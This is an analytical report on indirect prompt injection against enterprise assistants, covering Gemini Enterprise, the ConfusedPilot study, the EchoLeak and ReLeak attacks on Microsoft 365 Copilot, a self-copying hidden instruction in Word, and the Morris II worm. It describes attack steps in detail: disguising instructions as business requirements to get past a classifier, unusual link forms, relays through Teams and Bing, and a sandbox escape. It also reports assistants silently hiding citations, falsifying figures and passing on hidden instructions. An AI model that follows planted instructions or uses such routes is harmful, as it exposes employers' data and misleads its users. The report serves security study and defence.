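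Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search interact with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also reports that Google separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language-model workflows or retrieval-augmented generation as Gemini Enterprise.

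The separation could help Vertex AI Search because a search engine that only returns a list of documents has no component that could follow an instruction in one of them. To the extent that Vertex AI Search now works this way, a planted document is just a bad search result. Gemini Enterprise gains much less from the separation because it still has to put retrieved text into a prompt to answer questions. Its protection depends mainly on the changes to retrieval and indexing, which Google hasn't explained.

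Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, told SC Media that Noma doesn't know whether Google cleaned the content, changed its parsing rules or restructured the retrieval process. Yet Noma's report says the fix "addresses the core issue" of confusion between instructions and content. Without knowing how the fix works, Noma could have established only that its own attack no longer worked. David C of the NCSC thinks the core issue may never have a complete solution.

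In late 2025, Google wrote in its documentation that indexed connectors copied data into the "Vertex AI Search index". Google now calls the destination the "Gemini Enterprise index". The new wording is only weak evidence of the separation, because Google may only have renamed the index.

Google Cloud's *Connect to Google Drive* says that Agentspace Enterprise, as the product was then called, searched Drive live and did not copy files into its own index. The page dates from July 2025, shortly after Noma's report. The Google Doc version of GeminiJack therefore probably didn't need a synced copy, only a search that returned the planted document to an employee who had access to it.

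*Gemini Enterprise*, an entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, lists GeminiJack as a known vulnerability but reports no published safety evaluations or third-party tests of the product, so outsiders have little else to judge the repair by. The potential damage also extends beyond reading files. According to Google Cloud, the Drive connector can now share files, update them and move them to the trash. Blocking hostile images would not stop a planted instruction from misusing one of these actions.

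Another Google product, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, has a safeguard aimed at such actions. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, its policy engine compares each proposed tool call with the user's intent and with plain-language rules before the call runs. In principle, this could stop a search for salaries that follows a question about budgets. UMass Amherst presents the engine as a general defence against prompt injection, though, and doesn't connect it with GeminiJack.

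### ConfusedPilot

A year before GeminiJack, *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested Copilot for Microsoft 365 on documents planted in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing company files. The attacker in the study is an employee who can add a document that colleagues and Copilot can read. This attacker doesn't break into any system or tamper with anyone's prompt, and mostly wants to mislead colleagues rather than steal from them.

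In the main example, a saleswoman at a fictional company writes a false version of her manager's sales report that shows sales falling instead of rising. At first, Copilot presented both versions with their authors and links, so the sales director could see that they conflicted. After the saleswoman added a sentence claiming that her report took precedence over all others, Copilot presented only the false report, whether the sentence was at the beginning, middle or end of the file. Another added sentence, which used privacy as a pretext, made Copilot omit the citation. A false confidentiality notice made it refuse to answer, which also kept the director from getting the true figures.

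These examples show that the method can work but not how often, because the paper reports no success rates. The printed answers may also be partly illustrative, since they combine the falling percentages from the false report with the dollar amounts from the true one, and the paper doesn't mention this.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured timing more systematically. They filled SharePoint with documents made from HotpotQA, a public dataset for testing question answering. They used between 100 and 500 genuine documents on the topic and added planted ones equal to 1% or 10% of that number. Then they repeated the same query until Copilot's answer changed. In the attack that suppressed other sources, a single planted document among 100 genuine ones took effect after 74 seconds, while 50 planted documents among 500 genuine ones took 406 seconds. The confidentiality notice took longer, up to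 712 seconds.

Copilot also continued to use text that no longer existed at the source:

| What the researchers removed | How long it still appeared in Copilot's answers |
|---|---|
| A planted document | about 42 seconds |
| False text within a document that remained | about 74 seconds |
| A genuine document | about 164 seconds |
| Genuine text within a document that remained | about 183 seconds |

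In the example of a deleted report, Copilot repeated the false figures, named the manager as their author and gave a dead link. The director would have seen a trusted name on the figures and had no document to check them against. Because of the same delay, if someone shares a confidential file by mistake and deletes it a minute later, Copilot may still include its contents in an answer to a colleague.

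RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute this to periodic indexing. Copilot searches a stored copy, and the compliance check on its answers doesn't test whether the source still exists. They tested a commercial product from the outside, so their explanation is an inference, but it fits the delays they measured.

The timings describe Copilot in 2024 and may not apply to the current version. The threat has also grown since then. In GeminiJack, an outsider could plant the text, and the assistant sent data out of the company as well as answering an employee. A citation that reveals the document's author is less of a risk to an outsider than it was to the saleswoman, because an outsider could use a throwaway account.

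### When the copy and the source disagree

Gemini Enterprise removes deleted files from its index only during a full sync of documents, which administrators can schedule at intervals from three hours to seven days. Suppose a company syncs its SharePoint files in full every Sunday night, and an administrator deletes a planted document from SharePoint on Monday morning. The indexed copy can keep entering employees' prompts until the following Sunday, or for longer if somebody has paused the full syncs. After deleting the file, the administrator must therefore also make sure that a full sync has run.

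Permissions in the index can also be out of date. According to Google, the index combines a full sync, which records which group may open a page, with an identity sync, which records who belongs to the group. Administrators can schedule identity syncs to run every 30 minutes to seven days. Incremental syncs, which pick up only new and changed documents, don't include this information. If an employee leaves the finance department on Monday and the next identity sync runs on Friday, the index may treat them as a member of the finance group until then. Any planted text that their searches retrieve could direct the assistant to finance documents they should no longer see. Their searches could also retrieve a document planted in the finance folder.

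Some source systems identify people by usernames or old staff numbers, which adds another possible error. For these systems, Google Cloud's *custom connector* describes a mapping from those identities to accounts in the company's directory. If the mapping is wrong or out of date, one person's searches may run with someone else's access.

Authorship is harder to preserve than permissions because the index doesn't need it to decide who can see a document. A custom connector fetches documents from an outside system and, as Google Cloud explains, converts them into a standard format containing the content, the metadata and an access control list. The list records who may read the document, but not who wrote it. The connector can store the author's name in the metadata, but this helps only if the software attaches the name to every chunk and keeps it there until it assembles the prompt.

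A document's author can be recorded correctly without being the source of its false information. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe how the sales director could unknowingly save Copilot's false answer in a new report. The index then picks up that report as the director's work, and the saleswoman can delete her original. Later searches find the false figures in a document by a senior, honest author. To show where the figures came from, provenance records would have to cover the report's sources as well as its author.

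Companies can avoid some of these problems by searching sources live. Google still does this with Drive, sending each query to Drive and blending the results with those from other sources. A live search doesn't depend on the assistant provider's old copy of a file or its permissions. But it can still return a planted document, and it can be less accurate than an indexed search. RoyChowdhury and colleagues note that updating an index in real time would slow down answers and take more computing power. They consider some staleness acceptable when the documents are public or the answers are only advice, which excludes payroll and unpublished accounts.

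## Microsoft 365 Copilot from EchoLeak to ReLeak

The same researchers found ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and again in 2026, both times starting with an email. Aim Labs, the research arm of the startup Aim Security, reported the first flaw, EchoLeak, to Microsoft in January 2025. Cato Networks bought Aim Security that September, and the team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks under the name ReLeak in December 2026. Microsoft had patched all of them before publication.

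### A mailbox that any sender can write to

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches their mailbox, OneDrive storage and Teams chats, as well as the company's internal SharePoint sites. It reaches all of these through Microsoft Graph, a common interface to a company's data, as Ravia explained in Aim Labs' report *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025).

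The mailbox is the easiest of these sources for an outsider to write to, because they need only an email address, whereas getting a document onto a SharePoint site usually requires an employee to file it there. Aim Labs' attack worked regardless of who sent the email. Copilot can find the message even if the recipient never opens it, and the email passes every permission check because employees are allowed to read their own mail.

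The search still has to return the email. A short message occupies a single point among the vectors, so only a few questions come close to it. Aim Labs therefore sent a very long one, which the index would cut into many chunks. Each part was disguised as guidance on a different staff matter, such as leave, and carried the same instructions. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no retrieval rate. The team had also tried a subtler method on an OpenAI embedding model, using small spelling changes that a language model ignores but that move the text's vector a long way. They couldn't use it against Copilot because they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used.

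### The controls that EchoLeak passed

Microsoft had put several controls between a hostile email and the attacker's server. The first was a classifier, a program that sorts incoming text into safe and suspicious. Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a "cross-prompt injection attack", or XPIA, and the XPIA classifier should have kept the planted instructions from reaching the model. Aim Labs got past it by writing the instructions as though they were addressed to the email's recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot.

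Aim Labs then needed a way to get the data out. Copilot could reach only the company's own resources, so Aim Labs first had it write a link with the stolen data in the web address, hoping the employee would click it. Microsoft had anticipated this too, and its software removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. But the software recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown. Aim Labs used a less common form, which the software did not remove, and the attack then needed one click.

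If the attacker used an image instead of a link, the user wouldn't need to click, as in AgentFlayer. The same software was supposed to remove images from outside addresses, but it missed them for the same reason. But the web page's content security policy, which tells the browser which domains it may load images from, stopped the attack because the attacker's server wasn't listed.

But the list included several Microsoft services, and some of them fetch outside addresses on request. Aim Labs first found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. A Teams service worked without that step. The browser requested the image from Teams, which forwarded the request, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server. AgentFlayer relied on a similar weakness when it used Microsoft's cloud storage to get past OpenAI's check.

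Copilot's citations might still have alerted the employee, but the email included a request never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources. The year before, RoyChowdhury and colleagues had suppressed Copilot's citations using privacy as a pretext.

The attack could take anything in the model's context, including earlier messages in the chat and whatever Copilot had retrieved from Microsoft Graph. This would not include the whole mailbox, since Copilot retrieves only a selection for each question. The attacker didn't need to know what was in the context, because the instructions had Copilot pick the most sensitive item. Ravia calls the result a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity", though data theft is a loss of confidentiality rather than integrity.

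### LLM scope violation

Ravia calls the central fault "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted input make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an outsider used an email to direct what Copilot did with internal documents that the outsider could not open. This is a form of the confused deputy problem.

Ravia argues for another term because "prompt injection" is too broad to guide a defence, and compares "prompt injection" with "buffer overflow". Once programmers had singled out the stack overflow, one kind of buffer overflow, they could design a specific protection against it, the stack canary. This is a known value placed in memory where an overflow would overwrite it, so the program can detect the change and stop.

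The comparison shows what Ravia hopes for and what is missing. A stack canary works because the overflow has to cross a particular place in memory, but a scope violation has no such place. The model reads the email and the internal document as one sequence of tokens, and its answer doesn't show which sentence led it to mention the document.

Legitimate work also combines outside text with internal data. For example, an employee may ask Copilot to check a supplier's quotation against the department's budget. The definition allows this because the employee asked for the comparison. A program that enforces the definition must therefore track both what the employee asked for and where each passage came from, and determine whether the request covers the use of each passage. Aim Labs says it has developed guardrails that protect against scope violations, but Ravia's report gives no test results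 for them.

### The patch of 2025 and the case study

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, it scores 9.3 out of 10 on the standard CVSS severity scale, which makes it critical, and Microsoft classes it as "AI command injection". Ravia says customers could not have prevented the attack before the fix, since Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped it.

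Many accounts of EchoLeak draw on Reddy and Gujral's paper *EchoLeak* (2025), which analysed the attack about two months after Aim Labs disclosed it. Reddy and Gujral did not discover the attack, and they state that they used only public material and did not reproduce it.

They also describe earlier prompt injections as largely theoretical, with no confirmed real-world breaches. But EchoLeak was also a demonstration by researchers rather than a confirmed breach, and researchers had already broken real products, including Bing Chat. Ravia's claim to a first is narrower and easier to defend: in EchoLeak, the victim never had to point the assistant at the hostile text, and the data the attack could steal was not tightly restricted.

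The more useful part of Reddy and Gujral's paper is a table showing which steps of the attack each of eight defences would help against. They expect marking outside text (spotlighting) and answering from internal sources by default to help against the scope violation. They expect neither to stop the zero-click theft itself, but think human approval and strict rules on which addresses the software may contact would. They write at one point that the marks in the table reflect "our tests", but they ran no experiments, so the marks are predictions.

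The table and the text are inconsistent about one defence. In the text, Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. That seems right, since the email would not be in the prompt. But the rule would make Copilot less useful, because employees' questions about a project often concern what a customer or supplier has written. Reddy and Gujral would let employees explicitly ask for outside sources, and the planted email could then enter the prompt along with the others.

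### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three zero-click chains for stealing data from Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Cato used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts. Aim Security cofounder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the EchoLeak team had spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked.

Each chain began with an email that the employee did not have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot for ordinary help, Copilot read the email, gathered confidential information that the employee had access to and sent it out without asking for approval. The chains differed in how the data left:

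| How the data left | CVE number | What contacted the attacker's server | Patch date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image in Copilot's answer | CVE-2026-124115 | Bing | 15 November |
| A link in a file that Copilot created | CVE-2026-124132 | Microsoft's background processing of files | 11 November |
| Code that Copilot ran | CVE-2026-78501 | The code itself | 17 September |

Each of the three worked on its own, and Cato did not show them all working together. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Microsoft received the reports between 29 July and 20 August, so each repair took between four and sixteen weeks. Repairing EchoLeak had taken about four months.

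The image chain closely resembles EchoLeak but uses Bing instead of Teams. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* names Teams for this chain too, but Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico both name Bing. TechRadar also reports that Microsoft introduced the content security policy in response to EchoLeak. Ravia's report shows that the policy was already in force and that Aim Labs bypassed it with EchoLeak, so the image chain was the second attack to bypass it.

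SearchLeak had already used Bing to fetch an attacker's image, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*. Like CoSnitch, it starts from a crafted link rather than a document. Microsoft patched SearchLeak in June 2026, but within about two months Cato reported another route through Bing, so the patch had not stopped Bing from being used as a relay. The patch may have missed part of the same function, or Bing may have had a second function that did the same job.

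### When a command looks like a business requirement

Cato found that Copilot rejected a direct instruction in an email but followed a version presented as a routine business requirement for completing the employee's task. EchoLeak's email had used much the same disguise almost two years earlier, by addressing its instructions to a human reader.

This is a problem for any filter that classifies text by how it is worded. Few honest senders tell an AI assistant to disregard its rules, so a classifier can flag such a sentence with few false positives. But ordinary business email is full of requirements. Invoices must quote an order number, a form must go to the auditors in copy, and the joinery firm's supplier wants dates with the month first. Filtering out every such sentence would remove much of what employees want Copilot to read, but letting them through allows an attacker to write instructions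 in the same style.

Cato's requirement differed from an honest one because its author wasn't entitled to make it, and the wording doesn't show that. To tell them apart, a filter would need information about who wrote the text, what the employee had asked for and what Copilot was about to do. The last may be the most useful, because a request to send confidential data to an unknown server is suspicious however it is phrased.

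Cato's comparison doesn't show how often the disguise works. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor TechRadar reports how many times Cato tried each version, or whether the classifier or the model rejected the direct instruction.

### Data theft through Microsoft's own servers

A content security policy restricts only the browser. When Teams or Bing fetches an address, the request comes from Microsoft's servers, where the policy doesn't apply. Security specialists call this server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request for them. The problem is old, but Copilot adds a new way to cause it, because an email can now determine which addresses a trusted service receives.

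The file chain worked without the browser. Copilot created a document containing a link with the stolen data in its address, then saved the document to OneDrive or SharePoint. A Microsoft service that inspects newly saved files then visited the link. Cato reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico says the data could get out even after the chat ended. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* reports a delay of one to eight minutes and says nobody had opened the file.

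An employee could therefore not have stopped the theft by closing Copilot. A filter on Copilot's answer would not have caught the link either, because the link was in the file. As with ShadowLeak, the employer could not see the traffic.

A short list of permitted sites would not suit a service that has to examine unfamiliar links. OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT, which tests whether the exact address is already public, would fit better. But Microsoft would have to apply such a rule in every service that might open something Copilot has written, and the developers of a file scanner may never have considered that Copilot could produce hostile links. Microsoft could also mark files that Copilot created after reading outside text and prevent background services from following the links in them.

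Copilot's code interpreter runs model-written programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocked outgoing traffic. TechRadar reports that the sandbox relied on settings that directed programs to send traffic through an intermediary, and that Copilot could remove those settings. The restriction would therefore give no protection against an attacker who controlled the program.

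Earlier that year, Rubrik, a data security company, had found a weakness in a different part of the sandbox. Instructions hidden in a document could make Copilot's code escape the sandbox and give an attacker a two-way connection to the victim's Copilot. In this attack, called ChatMate, the victim had to upload the document and saw only a harmless answer about it. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* explains that the sandbox could not reach the internet, but the machine it ran on could. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-32193, in April 2026. By August, Cato had reported another way to get code to contact an outside server.

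### Defence in depth

After EchoLeak, a Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune that the company had updated its products and was adding "defense-in-depth measures", but didn't name them. Defence in depth means using several controls so that if one fails, others still protect the system. Copilot's protection fits this description. Permission checks limit what Copilot can retrieve, and the XPIA classifier screens what it reads. Software then removes outside links from its answers, the content security policy restricts the browser, and the sandbox confines its code.

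Part of the case for this approach is arithmetic. If four controls each stop nine in ten attacks and fail independently, only one attack in ten thousand gets past all four (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). EchoLeak met neither condition. The software that removed links missed the unusual form every time until Microsoft changed it. An attacker who can test the controls one by one can find such gaps and exploit them all in one email. The remaining uncertainty is mostly in how the classifier and the model respond to the wording.

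The controls made the attack harder. Aim Labs had to abandon its first link, its first image and its first relay, and Microsoft could break the finished chain by repairing any single step. But this advantage holds only for controls that the data must pass one after another. An attacker needs only one of the available routes to get data out. Closing the Bing route would have left the file route open, and the code interpreter was also open until September.

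Cato's researchers conclude that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The two reports support this for the injection itself, because an email posing as ordinary business still took control of Copilot. The conclusion is less convincing for getting data out. Cato needed new relays and a flaw in the sandbox, which suggests that the earlier repairs held, and Microsoft's patches came somewhat faster. Neither report gives an attack success rate, so they don't show whether Copilot had become harder to deceive. Cato also sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from a negative conclusion.

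Cato argues that as Microsoft gives Copilot more ways to act, the same weakness lets attackers extract data in more ways. Two of the three ReLeak chains used Copilot's ability to create files and run code. For each such ability, Microsoft has to find every route by which data could leave, including routes through services it built for other purposes, because an attacker needs only one that it missed.

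### No known victims

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak or ReLeak against a real company. Microsoft said it had dealt with EchoLeak before any customer was harmed. Cato said it knew of no customers affected by ReLeak.

Those two statements deserve different weight. Cato cannot inspect the mailboxes and server records of Microsoft's customers, so its statement mainly means that nobody has told it of a case. Victims did not open the email, Copilot could leave it out of its sources, and in EchoLeak, as Reddy and Gujral point out, the only visible trace might have been an image that seemed not to load. Victims would rarely notice such an attack, so there would be few reports even if someone had used it.

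Microsoft is better placed to check, because any data stolen this way would have passed through its own services. Once it knew how EchoLeak worked, it could in principle have searched its records for requests from Copilot's pages that went through Teams to unfamiliar servers. Finding none over a long enough period would be good evidence that nobody had used this route. In its statement to Fortune, Microsoft didn't say whether it had searched or how far back its records go.

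Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers, so no customer is still running the version that EchoLeak exploited. When each company has to install a patch itself, old versions often stay in use. The open question is what happened before each repair. When Cato published its findings, Microsoft had given customers little to help them answer that question for ReLeak, since the public records for the image and file chains were still empty.

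## Word documents that pass a hidden instruction on

In July 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, published an attack that makes Copilot falsify a Word document and copy the attacker's hidden instruction into it, so a report that an employee writes can infect the next one. Unlike EchoLeak and ReLeak, the attack does not steal data. Måløy had already manipulated Copilot through web pages and emails that year, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

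### Two generations of a financial report

Måløy (2026), in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, describes how an employee might set off the attack while writing a financial report. On a website they trust, they find a market analysis and save a copy, not knowing that an attacker has taken over the site and hidden instructions in the file. They then use the analysis as source material for a draft in Copilot for Word.

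The instructions are in white eight-point type. Word strips out colour and font size before it sends the text to the model, so the model receives the instructions in the same form as the rest of the analysis. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes Måløy's demonstration, in which one instruction was to halve every financial figure. The other, worded as a requirement for tracking sources and keeping the text readable, was to copy the instructions into the new document and hide them there. Copilot followed both without disclosing either.

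When every amount in a report is halved, the error is hard to spot because the columns still add up and the profit margins stay the same. The employee would have to compare the draft with the original accounts to see it.

Måløy then tested whether the infected first-quarter report could pass the instructions on by itself. He attached it to a new drafting session without the market analysis. Copilot halved the figures in the second-quarter draft and appended the instructions again. An amount that passed through both drafts would end up at a quarter of its true value. In an office, the second session might belong to a colleague who had never seen the market analysis, and the instructions would spread without further action by the attacker.

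The attacker doesn't need access to the company's Microsoft 365 system. In The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Måløy says that attackers "only need to share a malicious document with the victim." The employee may not have to attach it. In one test, Copilot searched OneDrive for material for a quarterly report and used the malicious analysis, although it was outside the folder that held the other sources. For this to work, Work IQ, the part of Copilot that picks such sources, still had to rate the file as relevant.

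If EchoLeak counts as zero-click, the OneDrive version of this attack should too, since the employee neither opens nor chooses the planted file. The Hacker News says the attack is not zero-click, because somebody has to start a draft or an edit, but EchoLeak also required the employee to ask Copilot something.

### Harm without an exfiltration channel

This attack needs only one of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, exposure to untrusted content. It works even if Copilot can't reach confidential files or send anything out, because it damages the document that the employee asked for.

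Much of the protection that vendors have added therefore doesn't apply. Microsoft (2025) lists deterministic blocking of known exfiltration methods among its defences against indirect prompt injection. This blocking uses fixed rules that don't depend on a model's judgement, and it can stop a hostile image or link. But Måløy's attack makes no outbound request that could be blocked, because Copilot reads some files and writes another, as it is designed to do. OpenAI's check on web addresses and Anthropic's proxy wouldn't help against this kind of attack either.

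The saleswoman in the ConfusedPilot study also used Copilot to mislead colleagues, but she first had to write a false sales report with plausible numbers. Måløy's attacker doesn't need to know any of the company's numbers. The instruction works on whatever figures the employee supplies, including ones that didn't exist when the attacker wrote it.

The attacker also never sees the result, which makes the attack less attractive to a thief, but it could still suit someone who gains from a predictable distortion. A bidder for a contract might hide an instruction in a brochure to raise rivals' prices in any comparison. Måløy demonstrated only the cruder change.

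### Two repairs in 144 days

Måløy gave Microsoft the prompts, videos and steps needed to reproduce the attack, and agreed to wait longer than the usual 90 days before publishing.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reported the attack |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed the behaviour |
| 3 April | Microsoft released its first mitigation, a new "Edit with Copilot" feature |
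| 9 April | Måløy found that his original wording no longer worked, but reproduced the attack with a new task, changing financial figures |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduced the whole chain, including the copying, on GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy published his account, with the attack still working |

Måløy got past the first mitigation after six days. It stopped only one wording of the attack, so he got around it by asking Copilot for a different kind of harm. In July, his modified instructions worked on GPT-5.6, a newer model than GPT-5.5, which Microsoft had deployed the day before. The test doesn't establish how well GPT-5.5 resists the attack, but it does show that moving to a newer model is not a lasting fix.

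Måløy thinks this type of repair cannot work because a model has to process the attacker's text to decide whether it is malicious, so the text can influence the decision. He compares this to running an untrusted program to find out whether it is safe, and says that adding another model as a guard only leads to "LLMs all the way down." The comparison fits best when the same model inspects the text and writes the draft. A separate classifier that can only accept or reject a passage may judge wrongly, but it cannot itself halve a figure or copy an instruction, and the attacker has to deceive both systems with one text. That makes the attack harder but still possible, as EchoLeak showed when it got past Microsoft's classifier.

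Microsoft had conceded something similar in June, in a post about the memory that AI assistants keep between sessions. According to The Hacker News, the company wrote that "Prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary" and that deterministic systems should control access to memory. Microsoft had evidently not found an equivalent control for drafting in Word.

When Måløy published, he said that no robust mitigation existed for the broader class of attack and that customers could not fully protect themselves. He withheld the exact wording but described the mechanism, reasoning that companies could not take precautions against something they had never heard of. According to The Next Web, Microsoft responded that its defence in depth blocks malicious instructions "at multiple points", and that customers should treat unknown content with caution and review what Copilot produces. This is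 a general strategy, and Måløy had reproduced the attack with all of Microsoft's current mitigations in place.

Telepolis' *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie* reported that a further fix was in preparation. Microsoft does not appear to have announced one by early December 2026, when Cato published ReLeak, but may have changed Copilot for Word without saying so. The Hacker News found no CVE number or separate advisory for the Word flaw in July, so customers had no official record to check for a fix.

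### Morris II

Self-copying prompts are older than Måløy's attack. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built one that spread among email assistants, and named it Morris II after the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. They define an "adversarial self-replicating prompt" as a text x that has this effect on a model G:

G(w‖x‖y) → payload‖x

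Here w and y are whatever surrounds x in the input, and the payload is the harmful result. Unlike most prompts, x makes the model reproduce the prompt itself as well as produce data, so the output can infect the next system that reads it. In Måløy's demonstration, x is the white text, w and y are the employee's request and the other sources, and the payload is a report with halved figures.

Cohen and colleagues wrote their own email assistant, which stored every message and automatically drafted replies with GPT-4 or Gemini Pro. The attacker's email enters one user's store. When a third person writes to that user, the assistant may retrieve the attacker's email as context. It then sends a reply that contains the attacker's instructions and contact details from other messages. The third person's assistant stores the reply, and the cycle can start again. The researchers ran the experiment on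 virtual machines on their own laptops to avoid releasing a worm.

They tested it on 50 real emails from one author's account, and varied how many stored emails the assistant put into each prompt. To spread, the worm had to be among the emails retrieved, and the model then had to copy the instructions and leak data. The rate of spread is the product of the two probabilities, which moved in opposite directions. These are the results for Gemini:

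| Emails in the prompt | Infected email retrieved | Instructions copied and data leaked | New infection, by the paper's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | once in 10–20 emails |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | once in 2–5 emails |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | about once in 10 emails |

A larger prompt was more likely to contain the infected email, but Gemini was then less likely to carry out the email's instructions in full. When scoring copying, the researchers counted only exact copies, although an altered copy might also have worked.

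In a revised version, *Here Comes the AI Worm*, Cohen (2025) makes the larger claim that each infected client infects 20 others within one to three days. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the revised study used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, and in one configuration about one generated message in five infected a new assistant. If both figures describe the same set-up, 20 infections would take about 100 automatic replies, all to people whose assistants were not yet infected. That speed therefore depends on a very busy mailbox and an assistant that replies without asking the user first.

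Morris II reports rates of spread for a home-made assistant. Måløy demonstrated two generations of a worm in a commercial product but gives no rate. Måløy's claim to be "among the first" to show such a worm in a mainstream office suite is suitably cautious. Willison (2026) says Måløy's example is the first hidden white text he has seen that is designed to copy itself.

An attack also spreads more slowly through Copilot for Word, because each step waits for a person to draft or edit something. In contrast, *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a self-copying attack that spread by itself through a production-scale system of AI agents, which are programs that act with little supervision. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports one that crossed between different makes of agent through files that the agents keep, with no human action.

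### What the spread requires

An infected report can affect other documents only when somebody uses it as source material. For the instruction to keep spreading, Copilot must copy it into the new draft in a form that people don't see, and it must still be there when somebody reuses that draft.

Multiplying these conditions together gives an estimate of whether the hidden text will spread, much like the estimates epidemiologists make for diseases. Suppose an infected document feeds n later Copilot drafts, Copilot copies the hidden text into a share c of them, and reviewers miss it in a share m of those. Each infected document then produces n × c × m new ones on average, so the infection grows if this product is above one and dies out if it is below one. If a report feeds four drafts, and c and m are both one half, the product is exactly one. Måløy's demonstration shows that c is above zero,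 but not how large it is.

Some documents are used in more drafts than others. A memo about a meeting may never be used again, but a quarterly report is likely to be used in the next quarter's report, the annual report and a presentation to the board. Word can draw on up to 20 files, emails or meetings for a single draft.

Microsoft could make hidden copying harder with a fixed rule that stops Copilot from writing in the same colour as the page, whatever the text says. The copied instruction would then be visible at the end of the draft, where reviewers could find it. The rule would not correct the halved figures, and an attacker might disguise the instruction as a dull footnote.

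Users currently have little protection. Måløy advises them to review documents before attaching them to a Copilot session and to check the results before sharing them. But reading alone will not reveal white text on a white background or a consistent change to a report's figures. To catch such a change, a reviewer has to trace each number back to its source, which The Next Web calls "not far from doing the work yourself."

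### A colleague's document with an outsider's text

In the second generation, the usual signs of trust are all misleading. The infected report has an employee as its author and owner, and it sits in an internal folder. A rule excluding files from outside the company would have blocked the market analysis but allowed the report. Microsoft's Defender for Office 365 inspects inbound email, which doesn't help when a colleague shares the report through the company's own drive.

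These labels are all accurate, since the employee produced the report, but with an assistant that had read a stranger's file. ConfusedPilot had already shown how a false figure can end up under an honest colleague's name. In Måløy's attack, an instruction ends up there the same way, and it can act again on data its author never saw. A colleague's name on a document therefore no longer implies that the colleague chose, or even read, every sentence.

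Måløy proposes that generated documents carry metadata listing their sources and the changes the model made. Telepolis notes that this would not prevent an infection but would help a company trace it afterwards. A label warning of outside text would be useful only if drafts inherited it from their sources, and such labels would spread quickly. If one file in twenty contained outside text and Copilot drew on 20 files at random, about 64% of drafts would inherit the label (1 − 0.95²⁰) and would pass it on when used as sources for later drafts.

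## How often planted instructions occur and are retrieved

Most of the attacks described so far are demonstrations. The researchers planted the document themselves and showed that the assistant would act on it, usually without saying how many attempts failed. An estimate of the risk to an ordinary company needs four probabilities: that somebody has planted a document where the assistant can search, that the assistant retrieves it, that the model obeys it, and that harm follows. The overall risk is their product:

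P(planted) × P(retrieved | planted) × P(obeyed | retrieved) × P(harm | obeyed)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability applies only to cases that passed the earlier steps. With invented values of 10%, 20%, 50% and 50%, the risk would be 0.5%. When researchers plant the file and hand it to the assistant in a demonstration, they set the first two values to 100%.

Taking the four values from separate studies is risky because one change can affect several of them. In the Morris II experiment, for example, putting more emails into the prompt made retrieval more likely and obedience less likely.

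### Hidden text in résumés

The largest count of planted text in real documents comes from hiring. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ. Of these, 83,277 came through its applicant-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and date back to July 2019.

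Their main detector first uses fixed rules to find text in each PDF that a person could hardly see, such as tiny type or letters close to the colour of the page. GPT-5 then classifies each hidden passage as an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a watermark left over from converting the file. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés across the two collections, or 1.19% of the first and 0.91% of the second.

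To check these results, the researchers built a second detector, in which a model compares an image of each page with the text that software extracts from it. Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés, and the researchers inspected some from each group by hand:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Deliberate hidden text confirmed |
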